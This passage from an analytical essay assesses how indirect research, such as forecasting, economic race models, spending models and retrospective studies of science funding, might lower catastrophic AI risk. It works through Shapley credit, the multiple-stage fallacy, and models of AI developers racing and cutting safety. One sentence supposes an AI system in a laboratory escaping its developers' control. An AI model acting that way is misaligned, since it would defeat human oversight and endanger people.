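A 2026 exchange about forecasting shows how easily people can confuse the two. During a wider dispute over whether funders should stop paying for forecasting, Vivalt suggested roughly estimating its potential impact. She was confident that organisations and governments with some interest in forecasts together spend more than $100 billion a year, though she expected the vast majority to do nothing substantive with the forecasts. She asked what share of any one organisation's funding is informed by forecasts, suggesting 1% as a possible figure, and how much forecasts improve that part.

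The critic who started the dispute was sceptical of arguments that multiply a small chance by a big number, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. Vivalt agreed, but explained that her 1% was an open question about a share of funding, not a probability. For example, a large organisation might use forecasts only in certain workstreams, and somebody could track how much money those workstreams control.

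The amount of spending that forecasts inform is different from the value they add. Suppose forecasts inform 1% of $100 billion in spending a year. An accountant could check that $1 billion. If the forecasts make this spending 2% more effective, they are worth $20 million a year, and if the improvement is 0.02%, they are worth $200,000. Tracking the money cannot show which estimate is closer, although Vivalt says she is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. Even a good estimate would not show any effect on catastrophic AI risk unless we also knew what the money was spent on.

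### How three contributors claim 300% of the credit

Suppose a law on reporting AI incidents lowers catastrophic risk by 0.03 percentage points. A researcher wrote the report it was based on, an advocate persuaded legislators, and a legislative aide drafted workable text. If any one of them had not done their part, there would have been no law.

When three contributors are each necessary for a reduction in risk, each can truthfully say that the whole benefit would have been lost without them. If each has a different funder, and each funder records a reduction of 0.03 points, the records add up to 0.09 points, three times the actual reduction. The mistake is adding the claims together, since all three describe the same reduction.

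The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide the benefit. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, and note how much the total rises as each one joins. Then do this for every possible order and take each person's average. Here the whole benefit appears when the last person joins:

| Order of joining | Who completes the law |
|---|---|
| Researcher, advocate, aide | Aide |
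| Researcher, aide, advocate | Advocate |
| Advocate, researcher, aide | Aide |
| Advocate, aide, researcher | Researcher |
| Aide, researcher, advocate | Advocate |
| Aide, advocate, researcher | Researcher |

Each person completes the law in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit, or 0.01 points, and the shares add up to 100%.

In *Shapley values* (2019), Nuño Sempere argues that people who want to do good should maximise their Shapley value, their share of the credit for a joint result, instead of their counterfactual impact. He points out that counterfactual impacts can add up to less than the total. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so removing either one would have changed nothing, and by the counterfactual measure neither deserves any credit. The Shapley value gives them half each. If ten people each publish a copy of a dangerous AI model, each can use the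 common excuse that the other nine would have done the damage anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of it.

The choice of measure can change what people do. In another of Sempere's examples, twenty people can either join one project worth 100 units, which needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Someone maximising counterfactual impact compares 100 with 10 and joins the big project. If everybody reasons this way, the group produces 100 units instead of 200. The Shapley value of joining is 5, so people who use it choose the separate projects.

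One serious limit of this method is that the shares depend on whom we count as a contributor. Suppose the researcher was really a think tank with eight staff, all of them necessary. The think tank gets a third of the credit if we count it as one organisation, but its staff together get 80% if we count them individually, because they are then eight of ten necessary people. Sempere found a similar effect when he divided the credit for a vaccination campaign between an Indian state government and a charity that sent out reminders. The charity's share fell from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when he treated the government as ten organisations instead of one.

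In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperation, but adds in a footnote that someone must first decide whether to credit groups or individuals. For a policy report with a dozen co-authors and several funders, that decision could matter more than the calculation that follows.

The calculation also requires knowing what every subset of contributors would have achieved. With three contributors there are eight subsets, counting the empty one, and with twenty there are more than a million. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) points out that this information is hardly ever available for social change. We can stipulate in the example that the law needed all three people, but in a real legislature nobody knows whether the aide would have found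 another report.

A Shapley share is sometimes the wrong guide to action. If the report and the draft law already exist and only an advocate is missing, an advocate deciding whether to help should consider the full 0.03 points, because all of it depends on that decision. A commenter on Manheim's essay gives a subtler case. Three teams can each spend 2 units for a 50% chance of developing something worth 8, and a second success adds nothing. The expected net benefit is 2 if one or two teams try, but only 1 if all three do. Each team's Shapley value is still positive, at one third, so all three go ahead even though the net benefit would be higher with fewer teams. Another commenter replied that a positive value only means that trying is better than doing nothing, and that the teams should compare it with their other options. That comparison only helps if they have better options. Otherwise,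 they need to agree that one team will stay out.

In *Shapley values II* (2020), Sempere himself outlines an impossibility theorem for dividing credit. He compares it to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A funder therefore shouldn't expect any formula to settle how much credit each party deserves. It is more important to count the law's benefit only once in the total and to ask what would happen without each new grant.

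### Underrating long chains

Indirect research usually works through several steps, so it is easy to dismiss by multiplying together a probability for each step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this problem the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method would then have given him a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

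Yudkowsky thinks several errors tend to occur together. When people estimate the probability of a later step, they fail to assume that all the earlier ones have succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, which tempts a motivated sceptic to list more steps.

Multiplying the chances of many steps can make success look too unlikely if the estimates ignore how each success makes later ones more likely. Suppose a critic says that a policy report will matter only if an official hears of it, reads it, agrees with it, has the authority to act, persuades a superior, finds allies, writes a rule and gets it enforced. Eight steps at 50% each give a 0.4% chance. But an official who has read the report, agreed with it and persuaded a superior can probably complete the remaining steps. If the first step has a 50% chance and each later step has an 80%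 chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance is about 10%. The report might also have an effect through a journalist or a colleague, even if the official never hears of it.

Yudkowsky's targets included Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had assumed at each step that the earlier ones had gone well. He conceded that this is hard to do properly, because imagining a surprise changes one's mind less than experiencing it. But he defended the method, which businesses routinely use to estimate what share of people will get through every step to a purchase. He thinks it works much better than guessing the final figure. It also counteracts the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. Yudkowsky had given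 only two examples of failure, and Kaufman wanted many more before anyone called the method a fallacy.

Kaufman makes the stronger argument about the method, but Yudkowsky's warning about the inputs is still useful. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and many real chains have many steps, any of which can fail. People can also be too optimistic about a short chain. For example, experts overestimated how often cities would adopt changes that had worked in the cities' own trials.

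### Dismissing work because it is indirect

Some critics reject research because it reduces risk indirectly, without estimating how much it reduces risk. They might argue that money should go to engineers because reports don't stop dangerous AI systems themselves. But indirect research can still have a large effect, and engineers' work often reduces risk indirectly too. Critch believes that technical research can help prevent extinction mainly by showing that a demand on AI companies is feasible before governments make it. Companies can more easily claim that a proposed rule is impossible to follow if the necessary technique is ten years away than if it already exists.

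An evaluator may also find no effect because of how they measured it. Côté and Steuwer, who write about charity in general, give the example of footbinding in China, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. An evaluator who measured the benefit of persuading each additional family before that point would have found nothing, or even a loss, since the first families to stop suffered socially. Similarly, if a bill needs 51 votes, a campaign that raises its support from 40 to 45 has no visible effect, though it has won 5 of the 11 votes the bill still needed.

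Demanding evidence can get in the way of producing it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that calls for "evidence-based policy" have been used to delay regulation and protect industries, including fossil fuels around 1985, and that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify, study and discuss the risks. For example, a rule that companies must report incidents does not prevent any particular accident, but rejecting it for that reason leaves legislators without the information about accidents that the reports would provide.

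A funder still needs some positive reason to pay for indirect work, because a method that could not have detected a benefit leaves open whether there is one. Côté and Steuwer cite research suggesting that up to 75% of the social programmes that evaluators tested had no measurable benefit, and they accept that a donor may reasonably prefer projects with known effects.

### Which mistakes evidence can correct

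Evidence can correct a mistake about how often something happens, such as how many officials act on the reports they read. But if an argument leaves out a step or counts the same benefit three times, the reasoning has to be fixed first, because until then nobody knows what to measure.

| Mistake | Question that exposes it | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating relevance to AI as relevance to catastrophe | Which catastrophe or risk factor would this change? | Reasoning |
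| Stopping at uptake | What did the reader do next, and why was that safer? | Evidence about the decision; mostly reasoning about its safety |
| Starting from a favourite tool | What would the decision-maker try if this tool did not exist? | Evidence, from testing the tool against that alternative |
| A theory that fits every outcome | What result would count as failure? | Reasoning first, then evidence |
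| Suspicious convergence | Would someone who started with the new goal choose this work? | Reasoning, with some help from evidence |
| A tiny guess times a huge stake | Could anyone tell this probability from one a thousand times smaller? | Reasoning, unless a count can replace the guess |
| Everyone claiming full credit | Do the claims add up to more than the total? | Reasoning |
| The multiple-stage fallacy | If every earlier step has succeeded, how likely is the next, and is there another route? | Evidence on success rates at each step |
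| Dismissing work as indirect | Would this method detect the effect if it existed? | Reasoning about the method, then evidence from a better one |

Suspicious convergence is the hardest mistake to identify. Lewis suggests checking whether the order in which people encountered two ideas predicts what they believe. A survey could ask AI forecasters whether they took up forecasting before or after they became worried about AI. If those who started with forecasting are much more likely to call it the best way to lower risk, bias is a natural explanation, but they may also know more about forecasting than the others. Lewis's test for that is whether insiders correctly predict how other experts' views will change, which could take years.

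## Economic models and measurements as a route to lower risk

An economic model can show what could happen if certain assumptions hold, for instance that two cautious companies would both cut their safety work because each fears losing to the other. Economists who want to lower catastrophic risk also need evidence from outside the model on whether real companies fit those assumptions and whether anyone making decisions about AI has used the model. This applies to research on races between AI developers, spending on safety, and AI's effects on growth and jobs.

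### Why a closer race can be more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

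A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, when teams don't care who wins, to 1, when they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by an amount Δ. The leader can work out how much safety it can afford:

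1. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ.
2. The rival's AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the rival.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e) to the rival.
4. The rival therefore does better by overtaking whenever s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

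So the leader cuts its safety to Δ/e, the highest level at which the rival has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the lead is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe without giving the rival a reason to overtake.

With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance. Halving enmity eliminates the risk when the lead is 0.5, but only lowers it to 80% when the lead is 0.1. Adding teams raises the risk, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer together than two teams competing alone. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

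Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge can be dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

This matters for indirect research because a report that ranks AI developers gives them this kind of knowledge. But in this model, the developer with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and finds that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover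 they are close cut safety drastically, and which effect is larger depends on how much luck matters.

### When catching up makes a race safer

A closer race can also be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that may deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the laggard avoids risky technology until it catches up. A closer race is then more dangerous, as in the older model. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it takes more risk in the hope of winning. The shared risk then falls when the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

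Some experimental evidence supports the idea of the desperate laggard, who takes more risks after falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. It found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. But people in an idealised race differ greatly from a government or a company's board, and the experiment does not measure how hostile real rivals are.

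Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a state can deploy a powerful system with a 30% chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance, and it chooses the weaker one because a 30% risk is too high. If engineers then cut the powerful system's risk to 15% and the state deploys it instead, the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 15%.

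Some critics reject the payoffs assumed in arguments for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Supporters of racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing raises several risks, may gain less than its supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, a country can have selfish reasons to hold back, and advice based on the prisoner's dilemma payoffs is unreliable even if the algebra is correct.

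### A race with numbers, and an accord without a speed limit

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to say how much competition matters. The model has three companies and covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. It will accept one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard (a running total of the danger) by at least

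**Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.**

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the commercial prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. If a common rule bound all three companies, a reduction of just 0.25% would justify the delay.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
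| All three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule slows all three | 69 months | 6% |

If only one company slows to the common pace, the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves.

Gan calls the calibration illustrative, which is fair because its inputs are assumed rather than measured. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and chose κ so that the model would produce that half. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the model produce the assumed half.

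He applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to internal safety controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It sets no limit on speed, so in the model the race goes on as before. It would be a remarkable success if the audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. But in the model the companies would also race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule applied as well.

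Gan's paper appeared in November, too late to influence the accord. It could still influence legislation, because the accord's text raises the possibility of making its steps law. For now, the paper isn't an example of uptake, because the modeller used a decision that policymakers had already made.

Other researchers have used race models. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised Armstrong and colleagues' model, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) used that model to assess a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to share extreme profits. In Dafoe's two-stage model, these papers are assets that might help with a later decision. To show that one did, a historian would want evidence such as drafts of a law from before and after a modeller's briefing.

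Even then, the basic warning would deserve little credit, because it is obvious without game theory. People in the industry already object that a company that slows down may lose its lead to a rival. The models are more likely to change a decision where their results contradict common sense, but those results depend most on the assumptions. A minister who had read only Armstrong and colleagues might try to widen the leader's lead. Stafford and colleagues' model implies that this could raise the risk if the laggard is hostile and capable. Choosing between the two models requires an estimate of enmity, which there is no agreed way to measure.

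### How much risk to accept

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks when people should stop using a technology that makes them richer but might kill them all. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI makes consumption grow at a rate g each year and adds a probability δ of extinction each year. Another year of AI is worth g in extra consumption. It costs δ × v(c), where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. People should therefore continue until

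**v(c) = g/δ.**

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their annual consumption. If AI brings growth of 10% a year at a yearly risk of 1%, then g/δ is 10 and using AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars, so eventually v(c) reaches 10 and they should stop. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal:

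| γ | Yearly risk of 1% | Yearly risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use AI for 40 years, with a 33% total risk of extinction | Stop at once |
| 2 | Use AI for 4.5 years, with a 4% total risk | Stop at once |
| 3 | Use AI for 2.4 years, with a 2% total risk | Stop at once |

Jones says that the yearly risks are "completely made up", and doubling one of them changes the result from 40 years of AI to none, which is a good reason not to take policy advice directly from the table. He does show that a person can value economic growth highly, use standard economics and still want to stop. But he also finds that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI extends lives as well as raising incomes, because the benefit and the danger are then both measured in years of life.

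### How much to spend

Two years later Jones turned to a budget question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). His main equation is

**s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.**

Let s be the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, δ the risk itself, η the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With deliberately cautious inputs, η × δ × V is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending nearly 1.8% of GDP would be justified. This estimate counts only people alive today.

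His fuller model gives a much higher figure. He assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which money could remove, and supposes that spending one whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. That depends heavily on how well the spending works:

| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | Best annual spending (% of GDP) |
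|---|---|
| 15% or less | 0 |
| 20% | 7.2 |
| 50% | 15.8 |
| 80% | 12.5 |

The first row follows from Jones's equations, and the others are his own results. Spending falls again at 80% because less money is then enough to remove most of the risk. Between 15% and 20%, though, the best level of spending rises from nothing to more than most countries spend on defence. Halving the value of a life from $10 million to $5 million has a smaller effect, lowering the best level only to 8.3%.

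Jones ran ten million simulations with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. These results depend on the ranges he chose, in which, for example, every level of effectiveness from 0 to 99% is equally likely. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, noted huge uncertainty about the underlying parameters, but praised Jones for not abandoning an important problem for lack of data. Both points seem right. Even if nobody yet knows how effective spending is, the model can still help a funder by showing that this is the number most worth learning.

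Jones's model is less help with indirect research. It assumes that more spending never raises the risk, so it cannot test whether a changed decision makes things better or worse, and it leaves out cases such as a training programme whose graduates go on to speed up dangerous AI. The model also gives a total for spending without showing how to divide the money between, say, engineers and policy fellowships.

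The New York Times highlighted the paper, according to *An economist asked, how much should we spend to avoid the A.I. apocalypse?*, a notice from Jones's institute at Stanford. Press coverage may bring an idea to an official's attention, but it doesn't itself change a budget. Even if a government raised its safety budget and cited Jones, an evaluator would have to ask whether it would have raised it without his paper. As Jones acknowledges, Richard Posner in 2004 and Jason Matheny in 2007 had already used the value of life to argue for spending heavily against existential risks.

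Uptake can also spread mistakes. In a forum post, one writer extended the model in Jones's earlier paper, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, to decisions about pausing AI, and suggested that Jones's insights may influence how policymakers think. In August 2025 the writer reported a coding error in the post's table of optimal pauses. The program had returned local optima instead of the best overall solutions. The corrected version recommended a pause in some cases, so anyone who had acted on the original table could have been badly advised.

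### Growth, jobs and whom to believe

Many economists who study AI measure or predict its effects on productivity, wages and employment. The most direct argument that this work lowers catastrophic risk is that it could help governments stay competent. Dafoe warns that AI could displace workers, concentrate wealth and make the world less democratic, and that these changes could increase other existential risks by making governments less competent. Good statistics might help a government anticipate mass unemployment, support the people affected and stay stable enough to handle AI's other dangers.

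Supporters also argue that policymakers can use measurements to judge which experts to trust. Economists strongly influence economic policy, and they disagree with many AI researchers about how fast things will change. If each group records its predictions now, perhaps through an expert forecasting panel, policymakers can later see who was right.

An ordinary economic statistic can substantially change an estimate of catastrophic AI risk. Suppose one school of thought expects AI to transform the economy quickly and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, while another expects gradual change and puts it at 1%. A minister who trusts them equally would start with an estimate of 10.5%. The fast school gives a 60% chance that productivity growth will pass some high threshold by 2028, and the gradual school gives 10%. If growth passes the threshold, the minister should put 86% confidence in the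 fast school, which raises the estimate to about 17%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 7%.

The calculation works only if the same beliefs lie behind both predictions, and they may not. An economist could correctly predict slow growth because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, but being right about that is little evidence of whether an AI system in a laboratory might escape its developers' control. Someone else could correctly predict fast growth but wrongly predict catastrophe, because the systems turn out to be both very productive and easy to control. The minister would do better to look for predictions that bear more directly on the disagreement, such as how soon AI will automate AI research.

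A more basic objection is that labour-market policy may have little to do with catastrophe. Better unemployment insurance would help a lot of people, but it would not stop a terrorist with a biological weapon or make a dangerous model safe. It could also draw officials' attention away from those problems. Dafoe's argument answers this only in part, because it works only if the statistics improve the policy, the policy keeps the government competent, and the government uses its competence on AI risk. The argument is strongest if AI disrupts work for years before it can cause a catastrophe.

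The case for economic measurement is much weaker if progress is fast. In Gan's calibration, at full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of the 18-month period. An agency that publishes employment figures once a quarter could report the disruption after most of the danger had passed, or not at all.

Growth measurements matter more directly in Jones's model, because g is one of the two terms in the ratio that determines when to stop. With γ at 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, growth of 10% justifies 40 years of AI, whereas growth of 5% justifies none. Evidence that AI's benefits are smaller than people expect might therefore strengthen the case for stopping, and evidence that they are larger would strengthen the case for taking the risk.

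Good news about growth could also make companies race harder. In Gan's model, raising the prize's share of the industry's value from 50% to 75% increased the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, and cutting the share to 25% reduced it to 49%. An accurate study of how much money AI will make could lead companies to race more or less hard, depending on what they believed before. A finance ministry that commissions such a study to lower catastrophic risk should be able to say beforehand which finding would change its policy on AI developers, not just on unemployment.

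## Retrospective studies: weapons, medicine and locks on nuclear weapons

A retrospective study starts with an advance, such as a new missile or a better heart operation, and works back to the research that made it possible. Several groups tried this on a large scale in the 1960s and 1970s, when governments wanted to know whether to pay for research with no practical goal. Funders of indirect work on AI risk face a similar question. The early results are discouraging for the method, because undirected research supplied 0.3% of the key advances in one study and about 70% in another.

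### Three studies

In Project Hindsight, the US Department of Defense examined 20 weapon systems. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with the older one it replaced and looked for the advances that explained the improvement. An advance counted as an "event" if it combined a novel idea with a later engineering application and fell within the 20 years before the system's development. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who summarised the project in the journal Science in 1967, reported that 91% of the 710 events the teams found were technology and 9% were science. Nearly all the science had a military or commercial purpose. Only two events came from research with no application in mind.

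The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's undirected research, commissioned what was in effect a reply. TRACES (1968), short for Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science, covered five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video recorder. Its researchers traced these innovations back as far as they could, through about 340 events, and classed roughly 70% of the events as "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge without special regard to its use.

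In 1976 the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps asked a similar question about medicine. Clinicians voted for the ten most important advances in treating the heart and lungs over the previous 30 years, and Comroe and Dripps, with many consultants, picked 529 articles that had been essential to those advances. They found that 41% of the articles were not clinically oriented and that 62% reported basic research.

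| | Project Hindsight | TRACES | Comroe and Dripps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 20 weapon systems | 5 civilian innovations | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine |
| What they counted | 710 events | About 340 events | 529 key articles |
| Coding rule | Technology or science; directed or undirected | Non-mission, mission-oriented, or development | Clinically oriented if the author showed interest in a disease; basic if the author looked for a mechanism |
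| Time window | 20 years | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Headline result | 0.3% undirected | About 70% non-mission | 41% not clinically oriented; 62% basic |

The figures in the last row measure different things. Comroe and Dripps count research on how blood clots as basic even if its goal is to prevent strokes. Since 62% of the articles they studied were basic and only 41% lacked a clinical aim, at least 21% must have been both basic and clinically oriented, so the 62% is not the share of useful research that came from pure curiosity.

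### Why Hindsight and TRACES disagreed

The usual explanation is the time window. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones, so a 20-year limit excludes far more of the non-mission research.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. Mission-oriented research made up about 20% of the events in TRACES, and development about 10%. If we apply a 20-year limit to TRACES and assume that all the development work falls inside it, 21 non-mission, 12 mission-oriented and 10 development events would remain out of every 100. Non-mission research would still account for about half of the remaining events.

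The coding rules probably matter more. Hindsight's teams looked for differences between a weapon and its predecessor, so they left out any science that both weapons relied on, such as the theory of electromagnetism. They also required an engineering application, which ruled out a discovery that helped engineers only by improving their textbooks. In TRACES, a separate team classified the events for each innovation, and a scientist who vaguely hoped to be useful could count as non-mission if they had no specific application in mind. Hindsight also followed each weapon through its development, when engineers solve many small problems, whereas TRACES stopped when the innovation was introduced.

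A longer window might have added very few events of the kind Hindsight counted, because these became rarer more than about five years before each system's development. But Sherwin and Isenson themselves accepted that undirected science had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more.

Each result suited the organisation that paid for it. The Department of Defense wanted weapons and efficient spending, and the National Science Foundation would have struggled to justify its budget if undirected research produced 0.3% of what mattered. This could have happened without any cheating, because a team judging hundreds of borderline cases can reach very different totals depending on which way it tends to decide them.

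### A famous figure that did not replicate

In 1987 Richard Smith criticized Comroe and Dripps's study in the British Medical Journal as unscientific and called for bigger and better ones. Grant, Green and Mason of Brunel University responded in *From bedside to bench* (2010) by trying to repeat the study, this time on neonatal intensive care. They concluded that the method, as Comroe and Dripps had reported it, was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

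They then tried a different method, using a survey of experts to identify five of the most important advances in the field and bibliographic databases to describe the research behind them. After a time lag of about 17 years, between 2% and 21% of that research counted as basic. This doesn't prove that 62% was wrong for heart and lung medicine in 1976, because both the field and the definition of "basic" had changed, and Grant and colleagues warn against reading too much into their result. But a figure that can fall this much when researchers change the method is a poor basis for a budget.

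Funders seem to have used it anyway. Grant and colleagues report that people often cited Comroe and Dripps's arguments, sometimes without naming them, to support more money for basic biomedical research. Between 1991/92 and 1998/99, the British research councils' spending on basic research rose from £444 million to £769 million. Grant and colleagues doubt anyone could show that Comroe and Dripps's paper caused the increase. If the paper did contribute, it is itself an example of indirect research that succeeded in influencing funding, even though its finding was unreliable.

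### What goes wrong when a study starts from success

Suppose a historian picks 20 laws that made AI safer and finds that think tanks had written about the ideas behind 16 of them. If think tanks had also written about the ideas behind 80 of the 100 AI bills that failed, a bill with a think-tank report behind it was no more likely to succeed than one without. Hindsight, TRACES, and Comroe and Dripps all started from successes, so none of them could make this comparison.

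This mistake is easy to make. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Baruch Fischhoff describes how people judge whether two things are related by focusing on cases where both occurred, such as the times rain followed cloud-seeding. They pay less attention to the times it rained without seeding or stayed dry despite it. We can learn little about the relationship from cases where both occurred alone, even if there are many of them.

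Tracing back from successes also leaves out the total cost of the research. Two undirected events in 710 would be an excellent return if the department had paid for three undirected projects, but a terrible one if it had paid for 30,000. To measure the return, someone would have to start from a list of all the projects and follow each one forward. A funder of AI policy work could do this fairly cheaply by following up on every report it paid for in 2022, rather than only its most successful ones.

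The time window can determine the conclusion in AI policy too. An evaluator who looks back two years from California's SB 53 finds the working group's report. Extending the window to fifteen years adds the fellowships, books and conversations that led the people who wrote it to care about the subject, which makes field-building look much more valuable. Neither window is wrong, but an evaluator should choose one before seeing what it contains, then check whether a different window would change the conclusion.

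Evaluators also know the outcome, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. In an experiment Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who were told that the British had won said that a British victory had been 57% likely.

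Knowing the outcome can distort a study of research in either direction. An evaluator who knows that governments eventually regulated a technology may think that an early report obviously led to the rules, or that the rules were bound to come and the report made no difference. Collecting forecasts at the time can help, as can showing judges the documents without telling them what happened next, though hiding the outcome is hard when it is famous.

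### Process tracing and its four tests

Even a perfect count across hundreds of successes wouldn't tell us whether one particular memo changed one particular decision. Process tracing, which looks for evidence that rival explanations would not predict, is meant for questions of that kind. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave names to four kinds of test, which differ in how much an investigator learns from passing or failing them. Here they are for the claim that a think tank's report persuaded a minister to change a bill:

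| Test | Example | If the evidence is there | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The minister's office had a copy of the report | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The report came out before the minister changed the bill | Slightly more likely | Almost ruled out |
| Smoking gun | A private note from the minister, written that week, gives the report as the reason | Almost certain | Slightly less likely |
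| Doubly decisive | A complete file of drafts and minutes shows whether the minister opposed the change until reading the report | Almost certain if it does | Almost ruled out if the file shows otherwise |

Real evidence rarely fits neatly into one row, so it is often clearer to use numbers. Suppose an investigator gives the claim a probability of 0.3 and then finds a document that is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes

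**(0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.9 ≈ 0.63.**

A second document of the same strength would raise the probability to 0.87 if the two are independent. If the second was copied from the first, the probability should stay at 0.63. This matters a lot in practice, because good stories about influence get repeated by people who heard them only from the person they credit.

Failing to find a document is evidence against a claim only if the investigator would have expected to find it if the claim were true. If the claim starts with a 30% probability, and the investigator had an 80% chance of finding the document if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, a fruitless search lowers the claim's probability to about 10%. If officials usually shred such documents, a fruitless search barely changes the probability.

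### The memo and the locks

In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (October 1958), Fred Iklé proposed putting locks on nuclear weapons and making more use of sensors that would stop a weapon firing in the wrong circumstances. Iklé was a researcher at RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for all the nuclear weapons that the United States had placed, or would place, with NATO commands (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). The locks, which became known as permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until somebody enters the right code.

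This looks like a strong example of indirect research lowering the risk of catastrophe. A social scientist who did not design weapons wrote a paper, and less than four years later the president ordered what it had proposed.

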